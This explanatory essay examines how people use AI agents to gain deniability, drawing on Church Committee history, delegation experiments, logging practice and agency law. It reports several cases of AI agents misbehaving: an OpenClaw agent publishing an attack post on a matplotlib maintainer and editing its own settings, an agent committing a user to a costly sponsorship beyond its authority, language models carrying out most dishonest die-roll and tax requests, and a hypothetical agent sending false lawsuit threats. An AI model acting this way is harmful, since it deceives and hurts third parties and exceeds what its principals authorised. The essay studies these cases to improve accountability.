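# How the demand for deniability works against auditable AI agents

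## What can be denied when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing files, to reach a goal someone gave it. A chatbot can advise a firm on how to chase a late payment, while an agent can look up the account, write the letter and send it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that spread very fast in early 2026, is typical. Its user sends it a goal, and it breaks the goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs and tries to get round obstacles, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

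Several parties are involved in such a system, and a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A lender's collections manager tells an agent to raise the recovery rate on overdue accounts to 60% this month. The agent sends 400 debtors a message threatening a lawsuit, although the lender has no plan to sue any of them.

The lender is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It is also the deployer, since it put the agent to work and controls its settings. The manager is the user, who gives the agent its instructions. (Someone running an agent at home is both principal and user.) The provider is the software company that sells the agent service. Authority passes from the lender to the manager, then to the agent, and sometimes to a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of the job. This sequence is the delegation chain, and here it ends in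 an email. A log is a system's record of events as they happen, and a good one would let an outsider follow the chain back from the email to the manager.

A manager may prefer that nobody can trace an AI agent's actions back to them. A person has deniability when they can credibly disown an act because no available evidence ties their instructions, knowledge or identity to it.

### Where the phrase comes from

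"Plausible deniability" began as American intelligence policy. On 18 June 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military affairs, issued directive NSC 10/2. It put the CIA in charge of covert operations, which it defined partly as operations planned so that outsiders would see no sign of American involvement and the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they were uncovered. The passage, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, did not call for keeping the president uninformed.

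By the 1970s the idea had moved inside the government. A Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho investigated CIA involvement in plots against Fidel Castro of Cuba, Patrice Lumumba of the Congo and other foreign leaders. Its report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), concluded that officials had stretched the doctrine to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. Officials talked in euphemisms, and subordinates kept their superiors half-informed so that the superiors could deny things later. The senators thought this absurd on its own terms, because a superior had to hear little enough to deny knowledge and yet enough, through double talk, to understand what was going on.

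The euphemisms did damage because officials understood them differently. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations for part of that period, testified that the agency had been asked to get rid of Castro, with "no limitations put on the means". He took that as authority to kill. John McCone, who directed the agency in the early 1960s, wrote in 1967 that phrases like "dispose of Castro" had meant replacing the Cuban government. One senator reminded Helms of the English king who never ordered Thomas Becket's murder but asked who would rid him of the troublesome priest. Helms agreed with the comparison.

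The Church Committee had cables, minutes and sworn testimony but still could not settle who had authorised what. It made no finding that President Eisenhower had intentionally authorised the attempt on Lumumba's life. Plotters shot the Chilean general René Schneider in October 1970. The CIA's files held several memoranda of White House contacts up to 15 October but no substantive ones for the following week, although a CIA official's calendar listed at least one White House contact in that week. Officials may have consulted the White House less that week, or they may just not have written up their contacts. William Harvey, who ran one of the Castro plots, may have been unsure after a meeting in August 1962 whether McCone objected to assassination or only to putting the subject on paper.

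A recovery target of 60% is an example of the "loose general instructions" that the senators also warned policymakers might use on purpose to escape responsibility for embarrassing acts.

### Three denials

The 1948 directive provided for a denial of identity ("this was not our operation"). The practices of the 1960s added a denial of knowledge ("nobody told me") and a denial of instruction ("I never ordered that"). Someone with an AI agent can use all three. Different evidence disproves each denial, so this section examines them separately. A case from February 2026 includes all three.

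An agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him. Some days later, the person behind the agent came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of posts on the affair, sets out what he could and could not establish.

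**"It was not my agent."** At first nobody claimed to own MJ Rathbun, and silence worked as well as a denial. Shambaugh asked the owner to get in touch and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controls the accounts can pass that test. To identify an owner who stays quiet, an investigator needs evidence held by others, such as registration details, payments, or the credentials the agent used to log in.

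Engineers are trying to build such evidence in from the start. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing the risks of agents, ask for identifiers and credentials that establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. They point to OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that the receiving site can verify their origin. Identifying the customer behind a request would also require the provider's account records.

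This is the weakest denial in the lender's case, because the messages concern the lender's own accounts and went out through its own email system. The manager might still say that a colleague borrowed the login.

**"I never told it to."** MJ Rathbun's owner denied ordering the attack, and no public evidence contradicts this. The agent's settings file, written in plain English, described it as a programming god and included instructions to hold strong opinions and not stand down, but no instruction to attack anybody. The owner's messages to the agent were mostly a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the owner usually told it to answer by itself and not ask.

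A written order to do the act would defeat this denial. Without one, the denial depends on how predictably the act followed from the words and settings the agent did receive, and it matters a good deal when those were written. The agent MJ Rathbun could edit its own settings file, and its owner claimed not to know when two of the file's more combative lines had appeared. A copy of the final file therefore cannot show whether a person or the agent wrote them.

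The lender's manager is in a similar position. The instruction "Lift recovery to 60%" contains no threat, and the manager's denial may be literally true. But other evidence could make the denial less convincing, such as a follow-up message telling the agent to use whatever works, a rule against legal threats that the manager switched off, or past figures from which the manager knew that honest reminders never brought recovery close to 60%.

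**"I did not know."** MJ Rathbun's owner also denied reading the post before it went up. That denial does not cover the six days after the attack, when the owner left the agent running. During that time the agent reported that people were reacting badly, and the owner told it to act more professionally.

To disprove a denial of knowledge, an investigator has to show that the information reached the person. An approval click or a reply to the agent's summary might be enough. A log that nobody opened is weaker evidence because it proves only that the person could have looked. Even so, the Church Committee called two officials' failure to ask about information they had received a dereliction of duty. In May 1961, Attorney General Robert Kennedy and the director of the FBI received documents that mentioned "dirty business" against Castro, and the committee found no sign that either man had asked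 what this meant.

Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, so he relied on indirect evidence. The agent had published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. It had researched and written its long posts faster than a person could. Its posts and the owner's statement also used different apostrophes. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without its owner directing or approving the attack, a 20% chance that the owner had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an agent.

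Those odds are a reasonable estimate from poor evidence. A 20% chance that the owner ordered the attack is far too low to hold them responsible for ordering it, but too high to clear them. Publishing the settings file did not help much because, as Shambaugh noted, the owner could have made it up, so even an honest owner in this position has no way to prove they are telling the truth.

### What might exist after the 400 messages

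Suppose a debtor complains and someone at the lender investigates. Six kinds of record might exist. In the table, a tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as the accounts database.

| Record | What it would contain | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The 60% target, any follow-up messages, the login and the time | Whether the manager asked for threats |
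| System settings | The lender's standing rules for the agent, with dated versions | Whether the lender forbade legal threats, allowed them or never considered them |
| Policy checks | Results of any automatic screening of the drafts, and any overrides | Whether a warning came up, and who dismissed it |
| Approvals | Who approved the batch, when, and what was on the screen | Whether a person knew before the messages went out |
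| Tool calls | Database look-ups, emails sent, sub-agents started | How a target turned into 400 threats, and under whose credentials |
| Messages sent | The texts, recipients and times | What the debtors received |

Only the last of these records is fairly sure to survive, because the debtors have copies. Like Shambaugh, they can see the act but not what led to it. The lender or the provider holds the other records, if they exist at all, and a company that supplies one tool sees only the requests that reached that tool.

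Bengio and colleagues would add the agent's written reasoning to the list, including the plans it considered and rejected. This might be the most telling item in the lender's case. If the agent had drafted a polite reminder and dropped it because reminders would not reach 60% by the end of the month, the link between the manager's target and the threats would be in writing.

### Why agents cut both ways

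An AI agent can leave records that make its user's role much harder to deny than if a person had done the work. A human collector who hears "60% this month" can work out what the boss will tolerate without either of them mentioning it. The senators of 1975 had to ask ageing officials what a phrase had meant to them more than a decade before. An agent's instructions arrive as data, and everything it does passes through software that can keep a copy. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observed that a company running an agent for its customers can see the agent's inputs and outputs by default, and argued that logs of these would let investigators tie the agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user.

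But agents also make denial easier. They accept a goal and start work without further instructions, and experiments have found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a goal without specifying the dishonest act. A human subordinate given the same goal might ask whether the boss really means it, and the boss would then have to answer.

Sub-agents can make it even harder to trace who did what. Chan and colleagues warned that there was no method for determining when an agent had created one. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues described systems that create, copy and destroy short-lived helpers so quickly that giving each a lasting credential is impractical, and pointed to temporary credentials as the alternative. If the lender's agent handed the drafting to a helper that existed for forty seconds, the log has to record the hand-over as it happens, or no one can trace the drafting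 past that point.

The operator can often arrange for few or no records to remain. By 2024 some cloud companies were selling language models to certain customers on no-logging terms, while still screening traffic for abuse in real time. Chan and colleagues noted that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. MJ Rathbun's owner got part of the same effect without a special contract by switching between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent did. Human helpers such as Helms and Harvey could be called to testify about what they remembered, whatever had happened to the files. But according to its settings file, MJ Rathbun started every session fresh and its files were its memory, so if they were deleted, the agent could no longer give an account of its work.

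Whether an agent leaves better or worse evidence than an employee depends largely on its settings, so the central question is who should decide whether the record exists. The manager who typed the target may want no log. The lender may want one to show that the manager acted alone, or may fear having to hand it to a court. The provider writes the defaults and the terms of service. The 400 debtors have the most to gain from a record of how the threats came about, but they have no say in whether the lender keeps one. A full log would also hold their names, their debts and whatever they wrote back about why they could not pay. Logging has to start before the agent sends its first message, so the decision has to be made before anyone knows whether there will be something to deny.

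## Experiments on delegating to avoid blame

Because few firms would let a researcher watch a manager decide whether to keep a log, economists and psychologists have studied simpler versions of the choice, often in games where strangers divide small sums of money. The researchers give some players an excuse for selfish behaviour and compare their choices with those of players who have no excuse.

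### Choosing not to know

The best-known of these games comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One player, the "dictator", picks one of two options, and the other, the receiver, has to accept it. Option A pays the dictator $6 and the receiver $1. Option B pays them $5 each. In this plain version, 74% of dictators gave up a dollar and took B, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013).

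In another version, the dictator still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know what the receiver would get. The receiver's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A paid the receiver $5 and B paid $1. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. A dictator who cared about the receiver had good reason to click, but 44% of dictators did not. Of those, 86% took A and the extra dollar. Among the dictators who clicked and learned that A would hurt the receiver, only 25% took it.

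Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design, which in economics usually means that even the experimenters cannot link a choice to a person. If that was true here, fear of exposure cannot fully explain the result, and some dictators were keeping the facts from themselves.

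Spiekermann mentions a kinder reading, which he had developed with a colleague. Some people may sincerely think that fairness demands a sacrifice only when they know it will help, and that under uncertainty they may look after themselves. Even so, he holds that people have a duty to find things out when doing so is easy and others stand to gain. A manager who never opens the agent's daily summary is in much the same position as a dictator who never clicks. (The law has its own test for such cases, under the name of wilful blindness.)

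### Letting someone else choose

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals could feel less responsible because they had not set the amount, and the agents could feel that they were only carrying out orders.

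In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how delegating a decision affects punishment. They put people in groups of four, with a decider, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. An equal split gave everyone 5 points, while an unequal split gave 9 each to the decider and the delegate and 1 to each receiver. The decider could choose a split or pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. One randomly chosen receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

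When the decider chose the unequal split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the decider and 0.75 from the delegate. When the decider passed the choice on and the delegate picked the unequal split, receivers took 1.31 points from the decider and 3.96 from the delegate. Delegating thus cut the decider's punishment for the same outcome by about 69%. Deciders seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when receivers could not punish and 56% did when receivers could. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not begin to punish delegators more harshly.

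Strictly speaking, none of these deciders had deniability. Receivers set a punishment for every possible course of events, so they knew who had chosen what, yet much of the blame still shifted. So even with a perfect log, people might not blame the right party. The log could show the 400 debtors that the lender's manager had handed the job to an agent, and some of them might still be angrier with the agent than with the manager.

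Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility, which explained the punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. People are responsible, on this measure, to the extent that their move made the bad outcome more likely. Let *a* be the share of deciders who choose the unequal split themselves, *d* the share who delegate, and *b* the share of delegates who then choose the unequal split. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unequal split is *a* + *db*. Delegating changes it to *b*, and the delegate's choice takes it to 1. If delegating raised the probability, the decider's share of the responsibility is

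(*b* − *a* − *db*) / (1 − *a* − *db*)

and the delegate has the rest. In the experiment *a* was 0.17, *d* was 0.56 and *b* was about 0.40. The starting probability was therefore 0.39, delegating barely changed it, and the decider's share comes to about 1%. Suppose instead that delegates had been almost certain to choose the unequal split, with *b* at 0.95 and the other values unchanged. The decider's share would be 83%.

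So on this measure, a predictable delegate gives little protection from blame. If the lender's agent has threatened lawsuits every time someone set it a steep target, a manager who sets another steep target bears most of the responsibility for the next threats. Old logs would be the natural way to prove that the manager could have foreseen them.

It is less clear how far a machine counts as a delegate. In another version of the game, deciders could hand the choice to a computerised die that picked the unequal split 40% of the time. They lost 2.98 points to punishment when the die picked the unequal split, compared with 4.64 when they picked it themselves. The die removed about 36% of the punishment, roughly half as much as a human delegate had. By the researchers' measure it should have removed none, because they assumed that only people can be responsible. An AI agent cannot be fined, just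 like the die, but it appears to make choices as a human delegate does.

### Telling a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who give instructions to machines. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release with the same title.

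Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. In each of ten rounds, a participant watches a die roll in private, reports the number and earns one cent per pip reported. Reporting a 2 as a 6 therefore earns four extra cents. The stakes are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report for them. The researchers varied how people gave the instruction. The last column of the table is an inference about what an investigator would find if the system had stored the instruction.

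| Who reported, and on what instruction | Honest participants | What a log of the instruction would hold |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, with no machine | About 95% | No instruction, only the reports |
| A machine, following a rule for each of the six faces | About 75% | A written lie, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" |
| A machine, trained on one of three example data sets | About 50% | The choice of a data set with inflated reports |
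| A machine, set by a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% | A position on the dial |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to use the machine, produced almost the same percentages among those who did.

People who write rules have to spell out the lie, and they can't later claim that "if the roll is 2, report 6" meant something innocent. People who use the dial don't have to request a false report, so they can truthfully say that they asked for profit and the machine found its own way of getting it. The training data fall in between, because users pick examples that contain inflated reports but never state a rule. The researchers also deliberately left some uncertainty by showing ten rolls but only five reports in each data set. An instruction like "Lift recovery to 60%" works like the dial, because it sets a goal without saying how to reach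 it.

The researchers had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules. Some participants evidently found it easier to write out a lie for a machine to tell than to tell it themselves, so distance from the act seems to matter even when the instruction makes the person's intent undeniable.

Today's agents mostly take instructions in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were less dramatic. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with the rule list, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a later tax game, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 83% of income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

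Independent readers of the die-roll instructions judged 40% of them dishonest, mainly because they saw partial cheating where the writers had admitted to none. An investigator with a complete log of a manager's messages would face the same disagreement, because the log would show what the manager wrote but not always what the manager meant, as with "dispose of Castro".

### What the agents did when asked

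Human agents often did not comply with requests to cheat in these experiments. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them more if they followed their instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute, 42% complied when asked to cheat as much as possible, while the language model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time.

In the tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. When asked to declare no income, 26% of human agents complied, compared with 61% for the machine. Across both games and four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), machines carried out roughly 60% to 95% of the fully dishonest requests, while people carried out roughly 25% to 40%.

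A compliant machine thus spares the principal a refusal as well as a witness, provided that nobody keeps its log.

Köbis and colleagues then tried three messages to stop the machines from misreporting. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and the last explicitly banned it. They put each message either in the system-level instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. This is awkward for a deployer, who would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and forbid it by name. The lender would need a rule against threatening lawsuits it does not plan to bring, because a general commitment to fair dealing might achieve little.

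All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these compliance rates are a poor guide to an agent bought today. GPT-4, the oldest, responded best to the added messages, so newer models were not necessarily safer even within that group. The results for the dial and the rule list are less dated because they measure what people asked for, not how a particular language model responded.

### How outsiders judge the delegator

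Managers have more reason to delegate to a machine if other people judge them more leniently for doing so. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found some evidence that people do. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's payment. About half could delegate to another participant and the rest to an algorithm that made mistakes at the same rate. The stranger could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to €4.

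The strangers were fairly generous even after a wrong answer. In the machine group, they gave an average of €0.85 to people whose own answer was wrong and €1.30 to people whose algorithm was wrong. In the human group, the corresponding averages were €0.73 and €0.83. Only the difference in the machine group was statistically significant (p = 0.041).

This only weakly supports the idea that people can shift blame onto machines. The researchers tested the gap in each group separately, and a significant gap in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ. The failures were also honest mistakes at a puzzle, and a stranger who forgives an algorithm for misreading a pattern may not forgive a lender whose agent bluffs about going to court.

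Other work supports the same conclusion. Feier and colleagues cite Bigman and colleagues' finding that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. That finding concerns only the algorithm, not the people behind it, but Feier and colleagues also cite studies in which people blame a human who monitors an AI less than a human who works alone.

American survey experiments from 2021 and 2022 found no such reduction in blame. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. The judge had decided alone, or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Among 2,765 respondents, the judge who had followed the algorithm got slightly more blame than the judge who had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale, although legal scholars had predicted that following an algorithm would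 protect the judge. The judge who had overruled it, which the scholars had predicted would be dangerous, got about 6% more. A further sample of 1,423 people showed no significant difference in either case.

Those respondents blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but this did not reduce the judge's share of the blame. Many of them seem to have thought that the judge had given up a duty to decide personally. One wrote that judges "hold the office". The statistical evidence for this explanation is fragile, but it would account for the difference from the puzzle experiment, where nobody had a duty to solve the puzzles personally.

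The survey was also about advice, whereas an AI agent acts. On this evidence, a manager could not count on an agent to deflect blame. This may be especially true in a job that consists largely of using judgement, but that is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the job.

### Using an excuse and looking for one

People may accept an excuse when it is offered without seeking one out. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, about half of participants delegated whether they had the rule list, the training data or the dial, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when the interface was vague. In the later studies with written instructions, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future. Likewise, Feier and colleagues found no significant difference between the share of people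 who delegated to a machine (56%) and to a person (46%). If strangers do judge people less harshly for using machines, the participants did not take advantage of it.

Other results suggest a more active demand. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. The principals preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Choosing an agent by its record resembles how a firm buys software, and it requires no dishonest instruction.

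Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied a decision in which the person deciding had no financial stake. Across two experiments, 5,639 people were asked to choose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net for one child, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the choice, but would then never learn the result. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to an AI when they could, compared with 7% who delegated to another person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 28% delegated to an AI and 18% to another person.

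The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donation was real, people left the choice to an AI more often (30% against 26%) and to a person less often (16% against 21%). Those with an AI available also rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5 against 2.63). People were randomly assigned, so the two groups are unlikely to have held different views beforehand. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to avoid making the decision.

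The shift in ratings is small, however, and there is little shame in wanting to avoid this decision, since nobody gained by delegating and both charities do good. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Some people use an AI for a painful choice because they think it is good at choosing, which gives them no reason to oppose a log.

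Managers may also distrust the machine too much to shift blame onto it. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would leave personnel decisions to an algorithm. Respondents tended to delegate dismissals more readily than promotions, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid blame. But the effect depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm first and how much they trusted its forecasts. Their aversion to algorithms outweighed their wish to avoid blame.

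These experiments don't show how much people would pay for deniability. In the game with the button, staying ignorant cost nothing. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main game, delegating earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for choosing the unequal one, so a decider who cared only about money would also have delegated.

In the version without punishment, a decider could take 9 points openly and lose nothing, yet six of the 35 deciders delegated. Five of their delegates chose the unequal split and one chose the equal split, so those who delegated received 8.33 points on average. If the six wanted the money but didn't want to make the choice themselves, they gave up about two-thirds of a point, or $1.60, to avoid it. Six people are far too few to rely on, and some of them may have been undecided.

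Firms pay for something similar. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a crisis-management company that advertised interim executives who would make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start "untainted". The buyer also gets the executives' expertise, and pricing that separately from the avoidance of blame is as hard as it is with an AI agent.

### What a log might change

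*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, tested whether people behave better when they understand exactly what their agent will do. The 788 participants used the same die-roll dial. Half of them could open a preview that showed, for each of the dial's seven settings, what the algorithm would report for ten sample rolls. Separately, half saw the usual labels, "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", while the rest saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

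The preview made no significant difference to the settings people chose. On a scale from 1 (honest) to 7 (maximum cheating), people with the preview chose 4.28 on average and people without it chose 4.09. Those with the preview did use it. They tried out 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for the others, and predicted their profits more accurately. The labels had a much larger effect. With "cheating" on the dial, the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people choosing maximum cheating fell from 31% to 20%, and the share choosing complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%.

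This changes the explanation of why people cheat so much when they use the dial. They could have been relying on either of two denials from the matplotlib affair, "I did not know" what the machine would do or "I never told it to" cheat. The preview ruled out the first denial, and people cheated as much as before. Cheating dropped when the new label ruled out the second, since nobody can set a dial to "maximize cheating" and claim to have asked only for profit.

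Some participants may instead have thought the game allowed them to maximise profit. They rated a high setting as more permissible under the usual labels than under labels with the word "cheating", which may have made clear that it was not allowed. Only the lowest setting produced fully accurate reports, and about a fifth of participants chose the midpoint, so an unknown number of the people whom Köbis and colleagues counted as dishonest may have thought they were striking a reasonable balance.

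Users see a preview before the act, while a log lets someone else check what happened afterward. Engelmann and colleagues varied only what users knew about the algorithm, so their null result for transparency is not evidence that logs fail to deter. It does suggest that previews could instead be used to establish what the user knew. If the log records that the lender's manager saw a sample of the threats on screen before approving the target, the manager can no longer deny knowing about them, whether or not seeing them changed the manager's mind.

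A designer who offers only innocuous labels also limits what anyone can prove from a log, because the log preserves whatever words the interface offers. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the software had to register every dial setting to carry it out, as participants could have worked out, yet only 15% were honest. Participants had little to fear from the record, since nobody was going to punish them and a high setting meant only that they had asked for profit.

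An experiment run through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt* comes closer to testing the effect of a log. As Spiekermann describes it, Ockenfels and Werner had 701 members of the public decide how to divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger, knowing that one pair would receive real money. In one version, the stranger learned only the amount received. In the other, the stranger also learned the total, and the person dividing it knew this beforehand. Someone with €3,000 could seem generous by giving exactly €500, half of the smaller sum. When the total stayed hidden, 7.6% did this, compared with 2.6% when the stranger would learn it.

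Disclosure thus cut the use of this trick by about two-thirds, although few people had tried it in the first place. Disclosure deterred people because the stranger, who had a reason to object, would see the figure. The 400 debtors, by contrast, cannot see a log that stays on the lender's server.

Köbis and colleagues say that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could offset some of the increase in cheating they expect. They did not test this. A test would only need to repeat the task and tell half of the participants that someone who loses from the cheating will read their instructions. This might make them more honest, but if they could also choose their interface, some who would have written "if the roll is 2, report 6" might set the dial toward profit instead. The log would then be complete and accurate but show nothing worse than a request for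 profit.

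## Who is liable for an agent's acts, and what a principal can still deny

Suppose the 400 debtors sue, and the only instruction anyone can find is "Lift recovery to 60%". Whether that protects anyone depends on whom they sue and what they must prove. The central step is attribution, which means treating an act or knowledge as the principal's own. American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they give it a lot of weight.

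The Restatement's rules assume human agents, so the easiest case to start with is a human collector who sends the same threats in pursuit of the same target.

### If a human collector had sent the threats

The lender is liable for what it authorised. Actual authority covers what the principal tells the agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers or prices, but the choice was reasonable, so the assistant probably had authority and the boss has to pay. Similarly, a collector with a 60% target could infer permission to phone debtors more often.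 The collector would find it harder to infer permission to bluff about lawsuits, unless the manager had tolerated earlier bluffs.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. If a principal gives someone good reason to believe that an agent may act for it, the principal has to honour the agent's deals, even ones it privately forbade. If the collector writes from the lender's email address and offers to settle a debt for half, the debtor can probably hold the lender to the offer. Desai and Riedl point out that without such rules, principals could keep their agents' profitable contracts and disavow the rest.

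A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. This generally requires that the principal knew the important facts. A lender that learns of the threats and keeps collecting the money they bring in may have ratified them, but a lender that never found out can rely on its ignorance as a good defence to ratification.

It is a poor answer to respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), the doctrine that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if nobody ordered them. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Inyoung Cheong and co-authors, notes that the scope depends on the job: drunkenness can fall within it for a sailor but not for a truck driver. Bluffing to meet a collection target seems to fall within a collector's job, even though it is a bad way to do it. The law also generally treats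 an employer as knowing what its employees learn on the job, so if the collector knew that no lawsuits were coming, the lender would probably be treated as knowing it too.

Respondeat superior makes the employer pay, not the manager, who is also an employee. Employees are still liable for wrongs they commit themselves, even on their employer's business, so to hold the manager liable, the debtors would need evidence of what the manager personally said, knew or neglected. With human staff, a missing instruction could therefore do a lot to protect the manager, though it did little to protect the firm.

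### Agent or instrument?

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship to which both sides assent. Desai and Riedl conclude that software cannot consent to one and that AI agents are tools. Human agents stay within their authority partly because they fear lawsuits and lost wages, which do not deter a program. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. For instance, an online shop's software interface can reject any request that lacks the right authentication, whatever the agent's goal.

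Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds more in agency law to borrow. He does not claim that it applies to AI agents directly, but he thinks comparable rules could help decide when the people behind an agent should pay. The most useful is the Restatement's rule that a principal is liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, as long as the harm was foreseeable. Kolt warns against copying the traditional rule that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control it has over the agent. If courts applied that rule naively to software, operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs, and the lender would do best to set a target and not supervise how the agent meets it.

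*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that applying agency law to AI agents is misleading. A human agent normally serves one principal, but several parties steer an AI agent: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that builds a product on it, and the user. Someone who asks an airline's AI agent for a flight under $300 may think of it as their own agent, but in law they are closer to a third party dealing with the airline's agent. The AI also cannot be a subagent of its provider. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and put the principal's interests first, but an AI agent has no assets to lose and follows its developer's instructions over its user's. That leaves the provider as the legal agent, responsible for everything the AI does, although providers can limit such duties in their terms of service.

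These positions are closer than they sound, since none of them treats the software as a legal agent in its own right. An employer's liability normally rests on a wrong by an employee, and a program cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense, so the debtors may have to show that some person was negligent. But the lender can no longer argue that its employee was acting on private business. If the lender had sent the 400 messages with a mail-merge program, nobody would doubt that the lender had sent them.

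A Canadian tribunal took roughly this view of a chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later, which was wrong. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02 and held it responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a static page or a chatbot. (The case appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on exactly this excuse.)

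Liability is harder to assign for an agent's acts than for its statements. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao proposes that courts search the interaction log for the point at which the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. In this case, the man had authorised the agent to find a way into Davos but not to agree to a large sponsorship.

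An employer is not liable for harm an employee does on a purely personal detour, or "frolic". Yao applies this rule to the most extreme departures, where an agent changes its own goals without checking with anyone. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues instead that it is more natural to treat every deviation as within the scope of an AI agent's work, because the agent almost never has personal business. That seems right for the lender, whose agent had no personal business and made threats that served the lender's own target.

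The table applies the doctrines to the lender's AI agent. The entries are inferences from the rules, not the holdings of any court.

| Doctrine | The lender | The manager |
|---|---|---|
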